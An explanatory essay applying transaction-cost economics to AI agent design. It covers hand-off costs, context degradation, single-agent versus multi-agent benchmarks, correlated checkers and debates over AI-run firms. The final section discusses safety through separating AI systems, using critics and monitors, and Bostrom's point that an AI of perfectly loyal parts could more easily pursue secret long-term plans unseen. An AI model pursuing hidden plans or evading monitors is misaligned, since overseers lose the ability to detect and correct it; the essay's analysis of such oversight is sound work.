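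Farrag stays much closer to the original scheme, treating each request to a code generator as a transaction between a person and an AI agent. He proposes that developers specify work more strictly in advance as the code becomes more specific to one project, write specifications that a machine can test as the generator becomes less predictable, and invest more in specifications as they use the generator more often.

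The proposal about specificity does not follow from Williamson's reasoning. Once its code is part of a project, a generator cannot use that position to demand a higher price, although the company that sells it might. Project-specific code may need a longer specification because it depends on conventions the generator does not know, but this communication cost does not always rise with specificity. For example, a line that sets the address of a company's own server is useless to anyone else but easy to specify and check.

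Farrag also compares strict specifications to hierarchy. In Williamson's theory, firms turn to hierarchy when they cannot write down in advance everything a partner should do. A complete, testable specification is closer to the opposite, a contract with few gaps. The other two proposals are sound, but for the ordinary reasons that unpredictable work needs tests and frequent use justifies the effort of writing them.

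Farrag acknowledges that code generators have no self-interest, but calls the difference "functionally immaterial" because unreliable and dishonest workers both need monitoring. He leaves open whether replacing opportunism with random unreliability would change the theory's predictions. It would, because the two problems have different remedies.

If a generator makes mistakes at random in 10 per cent of its attempts, a developer can reduce the error rate to at most 2.8 per cent by running it three times and taking the majority answer. Repetition would not help against a contractor who gains $500 by exploiting a gap in the instructions, because he would exploit it all three times. A $600 penalty would stop the contractor if he expected to be caught, but it would not prevent random mistakes. When the generator repeats the same mistake because an instruction is unclear, neither repetition nor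 a penalty helps much, and the developer has to write a better instruction.

Farrag also reports a small trial of written specifications with fourteen engineers on three projects in one organisation. In the two months after they adopted Spec Kit, a tool for writing such specifications, they withdrew faulty releases at most once a month, down from two to four times before. The share of code that they reverted within two weeks fell from 12–18 per cent to 6–10 per cent. Writing the specification and plan took 45 to 90 minutes for a medium-sized feature. The trial had no comparison group, and the AI models may have improved in the meantime. The results are consistent with better specifications reducing errors, but the trial did not compare more specific code with less specific code, so it cannot show whether asset specificity matters.

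## When is one agent cheaper than several services?

As long as its services share a goal, the contract-review company does not need to bundle them to protect specific investments. It can choose between four services and one agent by comparing costs. One agent is cheaper when removing hand-offs saves more than the company loses by giving up specialisation.

### Counting the hand-offs

Suppose the reader, researcher, drafter and checker each cost 10 per contract. A general agent needs more attempts at each job and costs 13 per step, or 52 for all four. The specialists cost only 40, but they have to pass the work along. Each hand-off costs 3 to specify, communicate and check. It also carries a 5 per cent chance of a misreading that costs 40 to put right, which adds 2 on average. The company should bundle when

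H(t + pL) > n(g − s).

H is the number of hand-offs, t the ordinary cost of each, p the chance of a misreading and L the cost of a misreading. On the right, n is the number of steps, g the general agent's cost per step and s a specialist's cost per step. In the example, the right side is 4 × 3 = 12.

| Arrangement | Work | Hand-offs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general agent | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Four services in a chain | 40 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 55 |
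| The same chain with a standard interface | 40 | 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 | 47.5 |
| Every service in contact with every other | 40 | 6 × 5 = 30 | 70 |
| Every service in contact, with the standard interface | 40 | 6 × 2.5 = 15 | 55 |

The standard interface halves both the ordinary cost of a hand-off and the chance of a misreading. In a chain, where each service communicates only with the next, separate services are cheaper than one agent if a hand-off costs less than 4, and the interface brings the cost below that. If all six pairs have to communicate, for example because the drafter asks the reader about definitions and the checker needs the researcher's memo, a hand-off has to cost less than 2, and the interface doesn't reduce the cost that far.

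### What a long job costs one agent

These figures assume that the general agent works as well on its last step as on its first. A language model works from its context, which includes its instructions, the documents it has read and its own earlier work. The context grows with every step, and models tend to make more mistakes as it does. A separate service starts with a short context but has only the information included in the hand-off.

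Suppose each step costs the general agent 0.2 more than the one before, because somebody has to correct a few more mistakes. For chains of different lengths, the costs are:

| Steps | Separate services | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 55 | 53.2 |
| 10 | 145 | 139 |
| 30 | 445 | 477 |

The single agent is cheaper for jobs of three to eighteen steps. In a two-step job it saves only one hand-off, and beyond eighteen steps its growing context costs more than the hand-offs would.

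Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, worked out where such a switch occurs when the aim is reliability. They measured unreliability by the negative logarithm of the chance of success, so that the losses from successive steps add up. Each step loses an extra λ for every token in the context, a token being a word or fragment of a word, and each step adds k tokens to the single agent's context. In a chain, a fresh agent takes over after every step. It reads a summary of s tokens and loses h because the summary leaves things out. The chain is more reliable when the number of steps exceeds

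2(h + λs) / (λk).

In their illustration, an agent works through a ledger with 400 tokens per transaction (k) and 300 per summary. With h at 0.02 and λ at 0.000005, the formula gives 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions. In longer ledgers, handing over after every transaction is wasteful, and the best arrangement gives each agent about √(2h/(λk)) transactions, or between four and five.

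If λ is zero, so that a long context does no harm, every hand-off is a loss with no benefit to offset it. Anchan and Sen use this to explain a disagreement among theorists. Tran and Kiela argued that one agent with the same computing budget does at least as well as a team that passes summaries, because a summary cannot contain more information than its source. Their argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of a long context. When Tran and Kiela corrupted the context heavily enough, the team did better.

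Anchan and Sen then tested their theory on artificial ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Some entries reversed or released an earlier entry and gave only its number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context. One system handled the whole ledger in a single conversation. The other started a fresh agent after every five transactions, with a short note from the previous one. They ran both systems on the same 100 ledgers at each length and counted how many ended with exactly the right balance.

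| Transactions | One agent | A new agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7 per cent when its context was under 2,000 tokens to 71 per cent above 36,000. It also had to reread its history at every step, so in the longest ledgers it processed about 2 million tokens against 200,000 for the chain. From measurements of the two kinds of loss, Anchan and Sen had calculated that the chain would do better from ten transactions onwards. They tested no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so the experiment doesn't show that one agent does better on short ones. With a model that handles long contexts better, the chain would start to do better only on longer ledgers.

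Their pilot study found that a long context can make a model worse at one part of a job but not another. They gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated text, and the share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5 and 6 per cent. However, the model sometimes failed to follow an instruction, given at the very beginning, to put the answer on its own line in a fixed form. It left out this line in 51 of 200 attempts at the greatest length and in none at the shortest. The number was right in 47 of those 51 attempts, but a program that required the line would have rejected them all.

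One agent can clear a long context by summarising its work and starting afresh, but the summary may leave things out, just as a hand-off to another agent would. Bundling the work into one agent therefore removes hand-offs only while the whole job fits comfortably into one context.

### Where systems of several agents go wrong

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular frameworks for building systems of several agents, on more than 200 tasks and with six expert annotators. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. The groups nearly match the three costs of dividing work:

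| Group | Examples | Closest cost |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ambiguous specifications, unclear roles, missing constraints | Specification |
| Misalignment between agents | Communication breakdowns, conflicting objectives, agents working from different versions of the facts | Communication |
| Checking | Inadequate or missing checks of the output | Verification |

The match is not exact, because services that share a goal would not have conflicting objectives. *ToMAS* (2026), a test of how well agents track what other agents know, cites these records as evidence that most failures come from problems with specification and coordination, not from weak models.

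Records of individual runs leave out many failures, though. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from research papers and from GitHub, where programmers report faults while building and maintaining such systems. Of the GitHub cases, 63 per cent were of types not among the 14. Somebody has to keep each hand-off working as the software around it changes, so the cost of a hand-off continues after the first successful run.

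A list of failures cannot show whether one agent would have done better on the same task. Cemri and colleagues noted that multi-agent systems often made minimal gains over single agents on popular benchmarks, but a fair comparison requires giving both the same tools and computing budget.

### Teams against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made such a comparison across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested a single agent against four kinds of team: agents that worked alone and pooled their answers, agents that debated, agents under an orchestrator, and orchestrated agents that could also talk to each other directly. The single agent got more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

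| Task | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6 |

The last column is generous to the teams, because a builder has to choose an arrangement before seeing the results.

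The records of the runs explain the extremes. In financial analysis, one agent studied regulation and news, another a company's official filings and a third the effect on its operations. They needed little from one another until the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents. Only the crafting was necessary, since looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

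Coordination also used up the budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns of reasoning on average, a team with an orchestrator took 27.7, and a team with an orchestrator whose agents also talked directly to each other took 44.3. If the total budget is fixed, each agent in a larger team has less left for its own work. Kim and colleagues concluded that beyond three or four agents, each has too little left for reasoning.

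They also proposed a rule of thumb that adding agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. The threshold is less precise than it looks, because they calculated it from two estimated coefficients, one indistinguishable from zero and the other no longer statistically significant after they allowed for the small number of benchmarks. Still, the rule was right in 15 of 16 cases on software repair and command-line tasks. If it holds, stronger models will make a single agent the better choice for more of today's tasks.

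Two companies that built such systems had already reached opposite conclusions in June 2025. Anthropic described the research feature of its Claude models, in which a lead agent splits a question among several others that search at the same time. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent in the company's own tests. By Anthropic's figures, such a team uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a single agent about four times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from using more tokens. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* adds that such teams suit questions that can be split into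 parallel parts, and are less effective for work with closely connected parts, such as programming.

Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued against dividing programming work among agents. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan, compares a divided task to a game of telephone, in which critical information gets lost. In its example, one agent draws the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another draws the bird. Each may do good work, but in a style that doesn't suit the other's.

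Cognition also gave an example of bundling. Some earlier programming tools had a large model describe a change and a small model carry it out. The forum post *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes Cognition as saying that the small model often misread instructions that were even slightly ambiguous, and that a single model now more often does both. The small model had nothing to gain from a wrong edit, so fear of opportunism played no part in the change.

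Cognition later moved some way towards using several agents. According to the summary in gu-log's *context-engineering*, Yan described an arrangement ten months after the original argument in which only one agent writes the code, while others review it or give advice. This fits Anthropic's experience, because agents that search or comment in parallel produce findings that can be combined later, whereas agents that write in parallel make choices that have to match straight away.

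Comparisons from 2026 mostly favour the single agent once both sides can spend the same:

- *PACE* (2026) pooled 474 comparisons from eight studies in which the single agent could try several times or had a matching budget. The teams scored about 4 percentage points lower on average. In one of the studies, however, two kinds of team came out 1.3 and 2.7 points ahead at roughly equal computing cost.
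- *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) describes an automatic search for better instructions, with the same number of model calls for one agent and for a team of three roles. The success rate rose by 9.7 points for the agent and 11.2 for the team, a difference well within chance. With two to three times the computing, the team only drew level with the single agent.
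- *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents on programming tasks. This doesn't make eight agents the cheapest choice. If one agent uses 100 tokens and eight use 40 each, the eight use 320 between them.

A good division of the work can still help far more than these averages suggest. Anchan and Sen describe an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, in which a single model that answered several times and took the most common answer beat six automatic systems for designing teams on almost every task, often at less than a tenth of the cost. One exception was a task that hid several investors' transactions in long tables of prices. A human expert's design, with separate agents for each investor, raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and the cost only from $478 to $555. The automatic systems gained at most 6.6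 points on this task and cost two to five times as much as the single model. The expert's design barely helped the weaker GPT-4o, whose score rose from 22.1 to 22.6. Shorter contexts probably don't help a model that also fails on the small steps.

The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that several agents make most sense where they really differ, for example in their permissions, models, owners or expertise that others can check. Four copies of one model with different job titles do not differ in this way. In the contract-review system, the researcher would differ if it alone had access to a legal database.

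### What a common protocol makes cheaper

The standard interface in the example reduced the cost of the chain from 55 to 47.5. Software companies now offer general protocols with a similar purpose, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which carries messages between agents. Klein and Wieczorek argue that a shared protocol keeps down the cost of adding a service. They cite early reports that connecting a new specialised tool through the Model Context Protocol often takes roughly constant effort, though they treat this as a first sign and not as a test.

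A protocol fixes the form of a message, but it cannot ensure that the sender included the right facts or that the receiver understood them. When the orchestrator asked about the liability cap without mentioning Swiss law, its message could have followed every rule of a protocol. If a misreading cost 120 instead of 40, misreadings over three hand-offs would cost 18. Separate services would then cost 58 even if a protocol made the messages free, and the single agent would still cost 52. *ToMAS* makes the same point about real systems, where agents often exchange messages successfully but fail to combine what they know.

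*Global Coherence* (2026) analyses cases in which each agent's work is right but the team's combined result is wrong. Suppose one drafter shortens the delivery period to 30 days in clause 4, while another gives the supplier until day 45 to announce a delay in clause 9. Each clause makes sense alone, but nobody was keeping track of the dates. In the paper's experiments, assigning an owner to the missing information removed such failures, whereas changing how the models reasoned did not. The builders could add a shared list of dates and make one service responsible for it, without combining all the drafting in one service.

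Hand-offs work best when the sender can pass on everything that matters. Anchan and Sen describe a system by Meyerson and colleagues that solved a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. It gave each step to a fresh agent, had several agents vote on the move, and passed along the position of every disk. The hand-offs had to be almost perfect, because if one in 100,000 had lost something essential, a million-step run would have succeeded only about once in 22,000 attempts. The reasons behind a redrafted contract, unlike a puzzle position, usually do not fit into a short message.

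Klein and Wieczorek build a larger claim on common protocols in *The Headless Firm*. They argue that the cost of coordination can grow with the amount of work done, not with the number of links between services. They divide it into maintaining connections, checking results, and oversight such as audits. Oversight grows with the number of tasks in any case, and a common protocol keeps the number of connections low, so checking decides the matter. For a task that involves k services, they give the cost of checking as

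bkᵞ + dqk².

The first term is the cost of checking each service's work against reusable tests, and γ measures how fast it grows. If γ is below 1, the tests for ten services cost less than ten times as much as the test for one. The second term is the cost of checking whether the results agree with each other, where q is the share of services whose results have to agree. With b = 1, γ = ½ and d = ½, the cost per task is:

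| Services involved | No results have to agree (q = 0) | A quarter have to agree (q = ¼) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 36 |

The table shows that the arrangement runs into trouble even if q stays constant, because checking becomes expensive when a task involves many services. According to the paper, the arrangement fails if q grows in proportion to the number of services in the whole market, but q is a share and can't keep growing past 1. Services that a task doesn't use add nothing to the cost of checking it, so a large market is not a problem in itself.

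Splitting work among several agents is expected to succeed in research and analysis, and wherever agents only propose changes that somebody can reverse. It is expected to fail for core financial ledgers and safety-critical control systems, where many parts have to agree exactly. Contract review falls partly in each group. Reviewing a hundred separate contracts needs little coordination, but the clauses of a single contract depend on each other, so splitting one contract among many drafters would be expensive to check.

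The theory predicts that the effort of adding a service and the coordination cost per task will both stay about constant as the market grows. Klein and Wieczorek have not yet tested either prediction, but they suggest measuring the effort from programmers' work records. They also point out that most company procedures exist only in people's habits and in the way they use their software. Somebody has to write these procedures down before any service can follow them or any test can check the result.

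### Checkers that make the same mistakes

So far nobody independent has checked the general agent's work. Suppose 15 per cent of its contracts contain a fault that costs 100 if it goes unnoticed. This adds an average of 15 to its cost of 52, making 67. A separate checker costs 6, including the extra hand-off, and finds and corrects 80 per cent of the faults. The remaining faults cost an average of 3, so the total falls to 52 + 6 + 3 = 61.

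This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the agent's, which is often untrue of copies of one model. In Anchan and Sen's model, a checker that would catch a share q of independent faults catches only

q(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the probability that the checker shares the cause of the original mistake. If ρ is one half, the checker catches 40 per cent of the faults, and the total is 52 + 6 + 9 = 67. The company has then paid for a checker and gained nothing.

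Voting has the same weakness. In the earlier code-generator example, a majority vote among three attempts cut random errors from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. If half of the errors come from a cause that affects every copy at once, the error rate is 6.4 per cent, and adding copies cannot bring it below 5 per cent. Discussion may not help either, because agents can pressure each other. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study in which such pressure suppressed correct minority views.

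A company might use a different model as the checker to get a more independent check. The nearest evidence in Kim and colleagues' work is about whole teams rather than checkers. On web research, orchestrated teams that mixed models scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. A weaker model may make different mistakes but also more of them, so the company should test how many of the drafter's actual faults the checker finds before paying for a second model.

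In experiments, a team of agents may also outperform a single agent only because the team has a checker, not because it divides the work. *PACE* therefore recommends giving both the same checker. A company can likewise let one agent read, research and draft a contract, and pay a separate service only to check it.

That service may catch more if it sees the work without the drafter's history. Anchan and Sen call this idea plausible but not established. It fits earlier findings that a model asked to reconsider its answer in the same conversation tends to repeat its mistake. It also fits Cognition's later practice of starting Devin's reviewer with a clean context. According to gu-log, that reviewer finds about two bugs in each set of code changes, some 58 per cent of them severe. The summary has no figure for a reviewer that has read the writer's whole history, so the clean context may not be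 the reason. Anchan and Sen propose testing the idea directly by running the same checker with the same instructions on the same drafts, once inside the drafter's conversation and once from a fresh start.

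## Does the absence of self-interest favour one large agent or many services?

A company that reviews contracts can compare one agent with four services by adding up the costs of hand-offs, mistakes and checks. Some writers on AI ask the same question about whole companies and economies run by much more capable systems. Several of them expect one agent, or many copies of it, to take over more and more of the work, because AI systems need not have the conflicting interests that make large human organisations hard to run. Others, such as Drexler, expect many specialised services.

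### Dai's argument for very large organisations

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that AI could remove most of what stops companies from growing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a single system that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as a person.

A large company can already spread its fixed costs over more customers, and a monopoly that supplies another monopoly can raise their combined profit by merging with it. Suppose one monopolist makes boat engines for 20 each and sells them to another, which builds boats at no further cost. At a price of P, customers buy 100 − P boats. If each company sets its own most profitable price, the engine sells for 60 and the boat for 80. They sell 20 boats and make a combined profit of 1,200. A merged company would count the engine at its cost of 20, sell 40 boats at 60 each and make a profit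 of 1,600, and customers would gain from the lower price.

Dai thought that companies nevertheless stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. He attributed nearly all of this cost to differences in values, which lead people to hide information from each other, require managers to monitor them, and create principal-agent problems, in which someone acting for another has interests of their own. In the example, merging adds 400 to profits before coordination costs, so it loses money if those costs rise by 500. It pays if every worker is an AGI that tries to do what the chief executive wants and the costs rise by only 100.

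Dai saw no reason, on efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI should not control the whole economy. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* adds that some governments might foresee this, nationalise all productive resources and put them under one AGI, which would let them outcompete countries that refused.

### Where Dai and Shah agreed

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed the argument with Dai while preparing a summary for his newsletter. He found it compelling for human-level systems that really try to do what their users want, but he doubted that it applied to Drexler's services. If developers optimise each service for its own task, there will probably be principal-agent problems between the services, such as between the drafter scored on short clauses and the checker scored on few errors.

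Dai agreed, and thought this counted against Drexler. If services have such problems and a single agent does not, competition will push developers from services towards the agent. He expected the same in AI research, where an agent that improves itself would pull ahead of a group of services with equal resources. Shah replied that this did not affect what he saw as the main argument for services, that they are technically easier to build.

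Shah's other objection was that loyal workers still know different things. When he worked in large companies, he shared the company's goals, but its plan was too large and complex for him to understand. Explaining the whole plan to everyone might take so much effort that even perfectly loyal workers would do better without knowing all of it.

Dai distinguished this from asymmetric information. A monopolist who asks a customer how much a product is worth to her cannot expect a truthful answer, because he would use it to charge her more. Copies of one AGI with the same values could ask each other and trust the answers. They would still have to move the information, but Dai expected that to cost much less.

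Dai borrowed a model from the economist Robin Hanson to address the problem of a plan that nobody can understand. In this model, each division of a company works as if it were independent, and the chief executive steps in only on the rare occasions when coordination brings a gain. Williamson called this selective intervention, and it breaks down in human firms because owners and managers have reasons to abuse it. Fully aligned managers would have no such reasons, so a merger could keep most of the plan's complexity inside the divisions.

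One drawback Shah saw in this was that the divisions of one company survive or fail together, so it is harder to tell which do good work than if they were separate companies. He guessed that the effect was small. Dai replied that headquarters could keep separate accounts and close divisions that lose money, though it might struggle to judge what a division is worth to the others. Shah had been imagining that each division would become a monopoly, leaving headquarters with no replacement for it, but he wasn't sure this would happen.

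By then Shah was more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than other coordination costs. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had once remarked that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai never found out which other factors Hanson meant. One factor, from team theory, is that agents can get stuck with a poor way of communicating even when they share a goal, as the document reader and the legal researcher could.

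They also disagreed about politics. Shah expected voters who fear concentrated power to preserve the laws that limit companies, and worried more about a government that no longer depends on its people. Dai thought countries that kept their economies divided would fall behind and lose influence. Shah answered that inefficient countries, unlike inefficient companies, do not go out of business, though he agreed that military competition would create the pressure Dai described.

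### The case for many services

Drexler's case for services starts from the tasks people want AI to do, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or designing a spacecraft. No single task needs every ability. An economy must also develop new abilities to meet new demands, but this can be another service. Drexler concluded that a single agent with all these abilities would offer no compelling extra value.

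He also argued that specialisation has lasting advantages in learning. People can study organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations at the same time because each subject depends little on the others, and he expected the same of machines. The work divides in a similar way, since whoever runs a chemical plant must coordinate chemists and accountants but needs only a little of what each knows. A single system that did all these jobs would still have to contain the divisions, and outsiders would find them harder to see.

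As evidence, Drexler cited a translation system from 2017. One component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, chosen from thousands. During training, these networks began to specialise in different aspects of language. This is good evidence for dividing work, but not for separate services, because the developers trained all the networks together as parts of one system and did not decide in advance what each should do.

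In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson compared the debate with old predictions about capitalism. Karl Marx and many others expected a few giant companies to absorb the rest. Economists have since studied what companies make themselves and what they buy, and most scholars do not expect companies to become huge even without regulation. Smaller companies tend to be more efficient unless they have a particular reason to bring work inside, such as those Williamson studied. Hanson thought that people who foresee one giant AI were ignoring this history. He thought they were also ignoring the similar history of large software systems, which need much more structure than beginners expect.

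The history of firms cannot settle the question, because Dai claims that AI removes what kept human firms small. That history is still a reason to be cautious about theoretical predictions of giant organisations. Dai himself recalled that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and he called this a cautionary tale.

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* points out that Drexler also has little to say about when people would want agents anyway, or about how concentrated the economy will become if only a few companies can afford to build very large models. Those companies might sell thousands of specialised services that all depend on the same few models.

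### Tasks that do not divide

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, discussed these ideas with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He used writing the piece as an example of a task that is hard to split. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and essays and which changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them.

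Ngo accepted that a very capable system might consist of many modules. He objected to requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each module does, because training usually finds a better division of the work than people can. The 2017 translation system supports him. He added that people use most of the same mental abilities in most of their work. If many services need the same abilities, it may be cheaper to build those abilities once, in one system.

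The forum post *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* takes this further. It argues that prices, contracts and companies exist because people cannot merge their minds, whereas AI systems can copy what another system has learned. It asks why such systems would stay separate enough to need trade. The post is a response to Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who had pointed out that models cost money to run and can take in only so much context. (Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, writes in favour of a decentralised future.)

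Readers replied that the best models may be best at nearly everything, but not within a single run. A copy that has read one company's files and conversations is in effect a specialist in that company. If models learned continually, their copies might also become so different that they could no longer share what they knew. The post's author answered that most jobs need little special context and that one system could switch between contexts. One reader suggested that the outcome depends on whether the amount of important context grows faster than a model's capacity to learn it, and guessed that it always will. Neither offered data.

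### What the economic models add

Hadfield and Koh think the obstacles to unlimited company growth seem intrinsic to people but not to AI. They describe two ways, besides lower coordination costs, that AI agents could make companies larger. Agents produce data as they work, and a company can use the data to train all its agents, so its costs may keep falling as it grows. Agents may also transfer skills from one field to another, which would help their owners enter new industries.

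For the second possibility, Hadfield and Koh cite *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023), which models companies that own scarce capabilities. Companies in the model can merge, split or acquire capabilities that nobody owns, and an arrangement is stable if no company would want to change it. In stable arrangements, the size of the largest company has upper and lower limits, which jump abruptly as different markets come to value the same capabilities. Hadfield and Koh conclude that AI could quite suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few very large ones. However, the model was about internet conglomerates, and it concerns who owns capabilities, not how many agents use them.

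Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning could not work well because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to put into words. A shopkeeper knows which customers like which products, and nobody at a distant office can know this for every shop. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this argument by turning local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere and by letting one decision-maker process far more knowledge.

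They use Grossman and Hart's kind of model, with a head office and two café managers. A manager can put effort into learning her neighbourhood's tastes, and the three parties later bargain over the gains. Let v be what a little more effort adds when she works with head office and has only her own café's equipment. Let λ be the factor by which this rises when the equipment of both cafés is available, and α the share of v that she could obtain without head office. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, her reward for extra effort is:

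- λv/6 if head office owns the equipment of both cafés;
- v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns her own.

Central ownership therefore gives her a stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α, and it always strengthens head office's incentive. If α is 0.2, joint use of the equipment must make her effort over 60 per cent more valuable. But if she cannot pass on her knowledge, the second café's equipment is useless without the other manager. Head office then gains nothing from owning both sets of equipment, and each manager should own her own set. AI removes this objection to central ownership if it can record what she knows.

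When there are N cafés and head office can handle only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With eleven cafés and α at 0.2, central ownership is better only if λ exceeds 6.8 when head office can handle two cafés, or 1.24 when it can handle all eleven. More processing power at head office therefore favours central ownership.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. In both cases the decisions moved to headquarters within one company, so they are weak evidence about whether separate companies would merge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local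 even in an economy run entirely by AI. A lander on Mars has to act for itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive.

Their condition on λ depends on people wanting different things, because the fractions in the managers' rewards come from bargaining over shares. If the managers and head office were AI systems with one common goal, ownership would not affect what they invest, as with the tuned document reader. The point about processing power would still help decide where to make decisions, but not who should own the cafés.

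Other recent papers start from similar premises and predict smaller companies. *Going Headless?* (2026) considers firms that sell complete AI products for fields such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy the whole product because combining parts from several suppliers was too much trouble. Now an agent can combine them, so customers will pay only for the parts that the agent would find hard to assemble. Klein and Wieczorek also expect lower transaction costs to shrink companies, except where moving a company's records to another system is expensive.

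### Owners, goals and agents

These predictions conflict partly because they are about different things. A system can have one owner or several, one goal or several, and one agent or several:

| Arrangement | Owners | Goals | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary company | One | Many | Many |
| Dai's company of aligned copies | One | One | Many |
| Specialised services from different suppliers | Many | Many | Many |
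| The engine maker and boat builder, if both keep a promise to maximise joint profit | Two | One | Many |
| One agent that runs a warehouse for two companies on an agreed plan | Two | One | One |

Dai's argument is mainly about goals. A company can grow without internal conflict if all its workers share one. But the company still consists of many copies, which have to tell each other what they know, so the argument does not favour one agent over many services with the same goal. Shah's principal-agent problems also come from different goals, and the builders may be able to remove them by scoring every service on the final result. Hanson's evidence is about owners. Drexler and Ngo mostly argue about agents, and about whether people should set the boundaries between them or leave that to training.

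The boat example shows why the absence of self-interest does not settle who should own what. Opportunism and hard bargaining gave the two monopolists a reason to merge, because each added its own profit to the price, but also a reason to stay apart, because a merged company would have to pay 500 for monitoring and internal conflict. Without either problem, the separate companies could pass engines on at 20, sell 40 boats and share a profit of 1,600. A merged company with perfectly loyal workers would earn the same. The choice then depends on any other costs that differ, such as those of moving information or maintaining two sets of records.

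*Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (2026) models organisations with limited attention. In one special case, merging two divisions never increases their losses, and it reduces them if the divisions' problems are related and the organisation pays attention to what they have in common. We would expect this if a merged organisation can always leave its divisions alone. The paper suggests that the result may not hold if a merger makes the divisions spend more on coordinating with headquarters. So even when workers are loyal, the advantage of merging depends on how much extra coordination it requires, which has to be measured.

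The same holds for the number of agents, which depends on the costs of hand-offs and long contexts. Loyalty doesn't help us to choose.

### What separation is worth for safety

The cases so far are ones where the people who choose an arrangement also pay its costs, but a serious failure may harm others as well. Suppose a company could save $2 million a year by replacing several services with one agent, and that this would raise the yearly chance of an accident that costs $10 billion from 0.01 to 0.05 per cent. The expected damage rises by $4 million a year. But if the company is worth $500 million and cannot lose more than that, its own expected loss rises by only $0.2 million a year. It will choose the single agent, although this makes society $2 million a year worse off on average.

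Separation could reduce such risks. Drexler wrote that developers can limit what each system knows, have some systems criticise others, test components one at a time, restart them from a saved state to control what they remember, and employ a team to attack the result. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares this to how institutions organise large projects. Competing models would draw up plans, people advised by other systems would choose among them, specialised systems would carry out limited parts, and monitors would report problems. Trust would come from this structure, so no single component would have to be trustworthy.

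This kind of safety partly conflicts with efficiency. A critic is most useful if its builders reward it for finding faults in work that another system is trying to get accepted. The two systems then have different goals, which is what Dai wanted to eliminate. Some of the disagreement that makes an organisation less efficient also acts as a check on it.

Human organisations have some of this check without having to design it. In a passage quoted by a reader of Dai's post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that an AI made of perfectly loyal parts would find it easier to pursue secret long-term plans, since it would have no disgruntled employees who could be bribed to inform on it. An employee who leaks a document may prevent a disaster even if the leak is opportunistic by Williamson's definition.

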